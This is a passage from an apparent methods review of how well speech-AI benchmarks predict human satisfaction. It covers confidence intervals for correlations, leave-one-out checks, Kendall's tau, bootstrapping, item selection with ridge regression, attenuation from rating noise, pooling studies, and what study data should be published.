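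The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation is the Fisher transformation. It stretches the scale near 1, where correlations bunch together, so that the error becomes roughly normal:

z = arctanh(r) = ½ · ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

95% interval for z = z ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

Here n is the number of systems, not the number of conversations. For r = 0.851, z is 1.26. With seven systems, the standard error is 1/√(7 − 3) = 0.5, so the interval for z runs from 0.28 to 2.24. Applying the inverse function, tanh, gives an interval for r from 0.27 to 0.98, so the benchmark average could be a weak or a nearly perfect guide to satisfaction.

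The next table shows what the same correlation of 0.85 would mean with more systems.

| Number of systems | 95% interval around r = 0.85 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 38 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 0.90 |

Unrelated measures can correlate by chance, especially when few systems are compared. The standard error of a rank correlation between unrelated measures is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of systems. That gives 0.45 for six systems, 0.41 for seven and 0.27 for fifteen. Two unrelated rankings of seven systems will therefore show a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 about a third of the time. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used fifteen models partly to reduce this error.

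### How much depends on one system

A simple check is to leave out each system in turn and recalculate.

| System left out | Pearson's r among the other six |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini (pipeline) | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.91 |
| Voxtral Small | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 0.84 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 0.72 |

Without Ultravox, the 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 0.97, so data from the other six systems alone are not enough to show that the benchmark predicts satisfaction. Ultravox still belongs in the analysis, because it is a real system and the benchmark correctly ranked it last. But a developer choosing among the six better systems should expect a correlation closer to 0.72.

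*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), a paper on scoring computer-generated text, warns that such outlying systems are common. It describes an alternative to Pearson's r: counting how many pairs of systems the automatic score puts in the right order. This also matches how developers use the scores.

The benchmark gets 17 of Gan and colleagues' 21 pairs right and three wrong, with one tie. The published accuracy of 0.810 is 17/21, which counts the tie as an error. Kendall's τ is (17 − 4)/21 = 0.62 if the tie is counted the same way, and 0.67 if it is counted as neither right nor wrong.

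The errors all involve the best systems. The benchmark orders only three of the six pairs correctly among the four systems that users liked best, but all six among the four they liked least. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared more than 40 text benchmarks with one another and also found lower agreement among models of neighbouring rank than among models drawn at random. They recommend reporting agreement for small groups of neighbouring models as well as for the whole set.

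They also found that Pearson coefficients ran about 0.2 above Kendall coefficients for the same benchmarks, along the line r = 0.86τ + 0.21. A τ of 0.62 would normally go with a Pearson correlation of about 0.74. That is close to the value without Ultravox, which suggests that 0.85 somewhat overstates the benchmark's agreement with people. A threshold such as "0.8 means high agreement" therefore makes little sense unless it specifies which coefficient it applies to.

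### Why 0.62 and 0.33 aren't the same kind of number

The highest Kendall's τ that Li and colleagues found on Talk Arena was 0.33, about half of 0.62. But the 0.62 was calculated from a single average over 40 tasks, while the 0.33 is the highest of twenty values, each calculated for a separate dataset.

Picking the best result from many benchmarks overstates their agreement with people. A single benchmark that ranked Talk Arena's six systems at random would score above 0.33 in 98 of the 720 possible orders, or 14% of the time. Among twenty independent random benchmarks, at least one would score above 0.33 about 95% of the time. The real twenty benchmarks overlap a good deal, but even if they amounted to only five independent tests, the chance would be 52%. Their maximum of 0.33 is therefore no evidence that any of them predicts votes.

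Averaging, by contrast, can raise agreement, because the quirks of individual tasks, such as an output format that one model handles badly, partly cancel. For a like-for-like comparison, Talk Arena's 14 task scores can be averaged too, using one minus the word error rate for transcription. The average orders seven of the 15 model pairs correctly and eight incorrectly, so τ is −0.07. Averaging therefore doesn't explain why the benchmark did better in live conversations.

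The benchmark average ranks GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen2-Audio and Typhoon in the same order as the voters did, and it also correctly ranks the pipeline above DiVA. All eight errors come from placing the pipeline and DiVA below the other four, when voters placed them above. The benchmarks don't seem to have measured one large advantage that the two shared, probably the quality of their written answers.

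Even the difference between 0.62 and −0.07 could be due to chance. For Kendall's τ, the standard error of z is about √(0.437/(n − 4)), which gives 95% intervals of −0.02 to 0.90 for the live conversations and −0.75 to 0.69 for Talk Arena. A test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.19. These approximations are crude for so few systems, but an exact calculation would require assumptions about how the systems were sampled.

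### New conversations or new systems?

Bootstrapping estimates a correlation's uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. A program draws a random sample from the data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The interval's meaning depends on what the program resamples.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) distinguishes three ways to resample. Resampling the inputs shows how agreement might change with the same systems on other documents, and resampling the systems shows how it might change with other systems on the same documents. Resampling both allows for both kinds of change, so it is the right choice for anyone who plans to use a benchmark on next year's models. When only seven systems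 are resampled, about 34% of bootstrap samples, or (6/7)⁷, would leave out Ultravox, so the interval would be very wide.

The methods were tested on three collections of human-rated summaries. The systems and documents were split into halves, and a 95% interval was calculated from one half to see whether it contained the correlation in the other. It did so 58% to 70% of the time when only documents were resampled, 72% to 87% with the Fisher interval, and 82% to 98% when both systems and documents were resampled.

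The Fisher interval did better than those figures suggest, because it is meant to contain the true correlation and the check compared it with a second estimate that had its own error. If both halves have the same number of systems, a perfectly accurate 95% interval would contain the second estimate only about 83% of the time. To predict the result of a repeat study, the interval has to be about 1.4 times as wide on the z scale. For Gan and colleagues' result, the wider interval runs from −0.13 to 0.99, so a careful repetition with seven different systems could find no correlation without contradicting the first study.

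*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can forecast the effects of changes in companies, shows how to report such a comparison. Across 12 models, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with their accuracy on real changes. A permutation test, which shuffles one set of scores 10,000 times to see how often a correlation this strong arises by chance, gave p = 0.0002. This is good evidence that the two rankings are related, but the strength of the relation is uncertain. The bootstrap interval is 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two influential changes at US banks lowers the correlation to 0.73. The bootstrap resamples the real changes and holds the benchmark ranking fixed, so the interval doesn't cover uncertainty in the benchmark scores.

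### Choosing fewer items and weighting them

Gan and colleagues also tried to predict satisfaction better than the plain benchmark average. Their method picks a small set of test items, then learns a weight for each. They released the results as the HUMANS benchmark.

Picking a subset of items is meant to save money, since running 18 models on all 15,964 items took about 1,520 hours of graphics-processor time and $2,400 in fees. Gan and colleagues describe each item with a list of numbers, then use the k-means algorithm to sort the items into as many groups as the final set should have items. The item nearest the centre of each group represents that group and is weighted by the group's share of the benchmark. If three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the benchmark and a model scores 1, 0 and 0.5 on their representatives, its estimated benchmark score is 0.60.

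For sets of up to 30 items, the numbers describing an item are the 18 models' scores on it, so two items are grouped together if the same models succeed and fail on them. For larger sets, the numbers also summarize the item's wording and sound and indicate whether it needs audio input or output. On six models not used in the selection, 50 items chosen this way had an average Pearson correlation of 0.934 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.856 for 50 random items. With 200 items, the correlations were 0.977 and 0.959, so careful selection matters much less at that size.

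So far the method reproduces the benchmark, including whatever the benchmark gets wrong about people. The second step, ridge regression, uses the satisfaction ratings. It finds the weights wᵢ and constant b that minimise

Σₘ (yₘ − b − Σᵢ wᵢxₘᵢ)² + α Σᵢ wᵢ²

where yₘ is system m's satisfaction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and xₘᵢ is its score on item i. The first term penalises wrong predictions. Without the second term, 100 weights could reproduce six ratings exactly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless for a new system. The second term penalises large weights, so the regression spreads its reliance over many items. A larger α makes this penalty stronger, and the program chooses α by leaving out each training system in turn and seeing which value predicts it best.

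Gan and colleagues' main result is a correlation of 0.978 for 100 items, which they compare in the abstract with 0.85 for the plain benchmark. They trained the regression on six of the seven systems, predicted the ratings of all seven, and calculated the correlation across the seven. They repeated this leaving out each system in turn, then averaged the seven correlations. Each correlation therefore includes six predictions for systems whose ratings were used to train the regression. They acknowledge that this inflates the value, which they use to compare one regression with another.

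The inflation is large. A procedure that memorised six ratings and predicted their average for the seventh system, knowing nothing about that system, would get an average correlation of 0.91 on these seven systems when scored in the same way. The increase that needs explaining is therefore from 0.91 to 0.978, not from 0.85.

A fairer test, in the paper's appendix, trains the regression on five systems and uses it to predict which of the two remaining systems people liked better. The test repeats this for all 21 possible pairs, and the table shows the share of pairs that the regression put in the right order.

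| Items | Without regression | With regression |
|---|---|---|
| All 15,964 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| 200 selected | 0.850 | 0.878 |
| 100 selected | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| 50 selected | 0.825 | 0.882 |
| 100 random | 0.830 | 0.757 |

The best result, 0.883, amounts to 18.5 pairs out of 21, averaged over many runs. The plain benchmark gets 17, so the whole procedure gains about a pair and a half. Regression on the full benchmark accounts for one pair of this gain, and using the 100 selected items accounts for the remaining half a pair. Part of the gain could come from the pair that the plain benchmark leaves tied, since almost any change to the weights will break the tie, and half of all changes would break it correctly.

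The figure of 0.883 is less precise than it looks, because its published standard error of 0.003 covers only the random choices made in selecting items. It doesn't cover the choice of systems, and all 21 pairs come from the same seven systems. Gan and colleagues also selected the items using all 18 models, including the two being tested. This leakage is mild because the selection used benchmark scores and no satisfaction ratings, but a new system would have had no influence on which items were selected.

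The most persuasive evidence is the comparison with random items, where regression lowered accuracy from 0.830 to 0.757. This shows how easily a regression on only seven systems can go wrong, and suggests that selecting the items protects against this. The released weights use all seven rated systems, so testing whether HUMANS predicts ratings of other systems would require collecting new ratings.

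### What more systems would allow

Large amounts of human data can't make up for having few models. Schaeffer and colleagues studied four text models that differed mainly in size. They fitted regressions to three of the models, using about 150 benchmark scores to predict human ratings, and then predicted the ratings of the fourth. Most predictions were close to the real ratings, but a regression that captured only the tendency of bigger models to do better would have succeeded too. Their table of correlations also had just three underlying dimensions, the most that four models allow. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the regressions and suggest that more models could make prediction reliable.

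*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the weights of benchmark questions to make the preferred model in each training pair score higher. The study used 4,364 text models and about 21,000 questions, with smaller models for training and larger ones for testing. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, plain accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.15 with one measure of helpfulness. Reweighting the questions raised the correlation to 0.71 and put 78% of pairs in the right order.

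That is much stronger evidence than a test on two held-out speech systems, but the preferences came from reward models, which are networks trained to predict preferences, because nobody has human ratings of 4,000 models. The gain also depended on which reward model was used. With another one, the correlation rose only from 0.04 to 0.33. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that reweighting works only if the benchmark already has some relation to the preferences.

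The amount of data the method needs is discouraging for speech. It needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions when Gutierrez and colleagues added models without knowing which were informative. As few as 20 well-chosen models could do as well, but the researchers identified these by trying many groups and found no way to recognise a good group in advance.

Having more systems also allows a more realistic test. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), an earlier method for shrinking text benchmarks, had results for 395 models and held out a quarter of them, either at random or by taking the most recent. Holding out the most recent models imitates how developers apply an old benchmark to a new system. With seven speech systems, holding out a quarter would leave fewer than two for testing. Speech developers also usually need help comparing systems that are close in quality, but *How Reliable is Language Model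 Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), which typically used 300 models to select items and 50 others to test them, found that very small benchmarks agreed with full ones mainly when two models differed a lot.

Speech researchers could rate more than seven systems, though they won't have thousands. Artificial Analysis already publishes callers' preferences for 25 speech systems. Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range. In their data, the standard deviation of Kendall's τ approached 0.25 when the comparison included only a few models.

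### Noisy ratings lower the correlation

Random error in the ratings pulls a correlation towards zero even if the benchmark is perfect. This is called attenuation:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ · R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Reliability is the share of the variation between systems' scores that reflects real differences, so a measure with no random error has a reliability of 1.

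We can use Gan and colleagues' standard errors to estimate how much noise in the ratings lowers the correlation. The seven satisfaction averages have a variance of 0.329 and an average squared standard error of 0.017, so their reliability is 1 − 0.017/0.329 = 0.95. If we assume the benchmark score has no error, correcting for this noise raises the correlation from 0.851 to 0.851/√0.95 = 0.87. Noise in the ratings therefore explains very little of the gap between 0.85 and 1.

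Noise in the ratings would explain much more in a smaller study. With ten conversations per system instead of about 111, the noise variance would be about 0.19 and the reliability 0.62. The same benchmark would then typically show a correlation of 0.69, and a reader might blame the benchmark for a fault in the ratings. The correction removes the average effect of noise but not the uncertainty from having only seven systems, and in small samples it can produce correlations above 1, which are impossible.

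Noise is also why a model judge needs the human agreement level as its yardstick. The square-root ceiling calculated earlier for judges of speaking style applies to comparisons with one person. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.25, it is 0.50. The ceiling is higher when the comparison is with an average over several people. The reliability of an average of k raters is

R(k) = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

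where r is the correlation between two raters. For four raters and r = 0.25, R is 0.57 and the ceiling rises to 0.76. A judge with a correlation of 0.50 is therefore as good as possible if the comparison is with single raters, and well short of the ceiling if it is with the average of four.

Disagreement between people also limits how often a judge can match their votes. Suppose each person independently gives the verdict most people would give with probability q. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In the S2S-Arena study of spoken replies, two people agreed on 83.7% of pairs, which makes q about 91%. A judge that always gave the verdict most people would give would therefore match people on about 91% of pairs, compared with 82.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

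### Combining several studies

When single studies are too small, their results can be combined. Correlations shouldn't be averaged directly, because the correlation scale is uneven. For example, the average of 0.20 and 0.98 is 0.59, but averaging their z values and converting back gives 0.85. The standard procedure is to convert each correlation to z, average the z values weighted by the inverse of their variances, and convert the result back to a correlation.

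For example, for the two averages of many tasks, agreement with people is τ = 0.62 across seven systems in live conversation and τ = −0.07 across six on Talk Arena. Fisher's transformation converts these to z values of 0.72 and −0.07, with variances of 0.437/3 = 0.146 and 0.437/2 = 0.219. Weighting each z by the inverse of its variance gives a mean of 0.41, which converts back to a pooled τ of 0.39, with a 95% interval of −0.17 to 0.76.

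That calculation assumes that both studies estimate the same true correlation and differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis assumes instead that each study has its own true correlation, scattered around a common average. It estimates the variance of that scatter from how much the results differ beyond what chance predicts, and adds it to each study's own variance:

Weight of study k = 1 / (vₖ + V)

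Here vₖ is the variance of study k's estimate, and V, the variance between studies, is about 0.13. The pooled τ becomes 0.36 and the interval widens to −0.38 to 0.82. Two studies are far too few to estimate V well, so even this interval is probably too narrow.

Both calculations also treat the studies as independent, although versions of GPT-4o appear in both studies. If a system's popularity is unusual for its benchmark scores, it will skew every study that includes it in the same way. Early speech studies often include Moshi near the bottom, and such a weak system raises the correlation each time, so five of these studies provide less evidence than five independent ones.

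Results are more dependent on each other within a study than across studies. Li and colleagues compare all twenty datasets with the same votes on the same six systems, so the results aren't twenty independent replications. Each system appears in six of the 21 pairs in Gan and colleagues' study. An analyst can allow for this dependence by resampling whole systems, keeping or dropping all of a system's results together, both within and across studies. Deutsch and colleagues describe Williams' test for comparing how well two automatic measures agree with the same human scores. The test accounts for how strongly the two measures correlate with each other. In their simulations, a permutation test that randomly swaps the two measures' scores was better at detecting real differences than Williams' test.

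If two studies rate several of the same systems, an analyst can use those systems to put the ratings on a common scale and then analyse all the systems together, which is better than averaging correlations. However, the overlap is often small. Epoch AI, which tracks results on many AI benchmarks, required every pair of benchmarks in its comparison to share at least five models, and only 15 benchmarks met that requirement. Linking also assumes that the shared systems would keep their order in both settings. They may not, as with the two versions of GPT Realtime that swapped places between arenas.

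System-level and item-level correlations shouldn't be pooled, because they measure different things. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), a study of generated text, only one automatic metric correlated significantly with a human rating at the system level, while all of them did at the sentence level, because there were many more sentences than systems. If the two sets of results were pooled, the thousands of sentences would outweigh the handful of systems.

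Pooling is also meaningless when the studies measure different things. The 0.36 calculated above combines results from people who read one written answer with results from people who talked to a system for ten minutes. A developer of either kind of product would do better to use the one relevant study, even though its result is uncertain. It is equally meaningless to pool results picked as the best of twenty with single planned comparisons, or to average a test of emotion recognition with a test of predicted voice quality. A pooled figure is useful if the reader can name the benchmark, the kind of listener and the range of systems it describes.

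### What to publish

Almost every calculation in this section relies on one table from Gan and colleagues, which lists each system's average ratings, standard errors, number of conversations and benchmark score. The checks on single systems and noisy ratings would have been impossible with only a correlation coefficient. More decimals would have helped, since three weren't enough to separate GPT-4o-audio from Qwen3-Omni.

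Individual votes or ratings are even more useful. Each needs an anonymous code for the person, the exact version and settings of the system, the task, the order of presentation, and whether the vote was a tie. Other researchers can then resample people, tasks and systems separately, remove careless raters, or test whether the result depends on one kind of request. Item-level benchmark scores allow the same checks on the benchmark, and let researchers try new ways of weighting the scores without running the models again.

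A study should also list every system and benchmark its authors tried, including those they dropped. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a measured correlation depends on which inputs and even which systems are included. Readers need to know whether the authors chose the systems because they were the strongest, or the benchmark because it correlated best, so that they can allow for it. *RehearsalBench* set five criteria for agreement before the comparison and labelled a sixth check as a later addition, so readers can tell a planned test from one suggested by the data.

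For held-out tests, researchers should state which systems influenced the choice of items, the weights and the size of the final set, since each of these choices can leak information about the test systems. The cleanest test is to publish predictions for new systems before anyone rates those systems.
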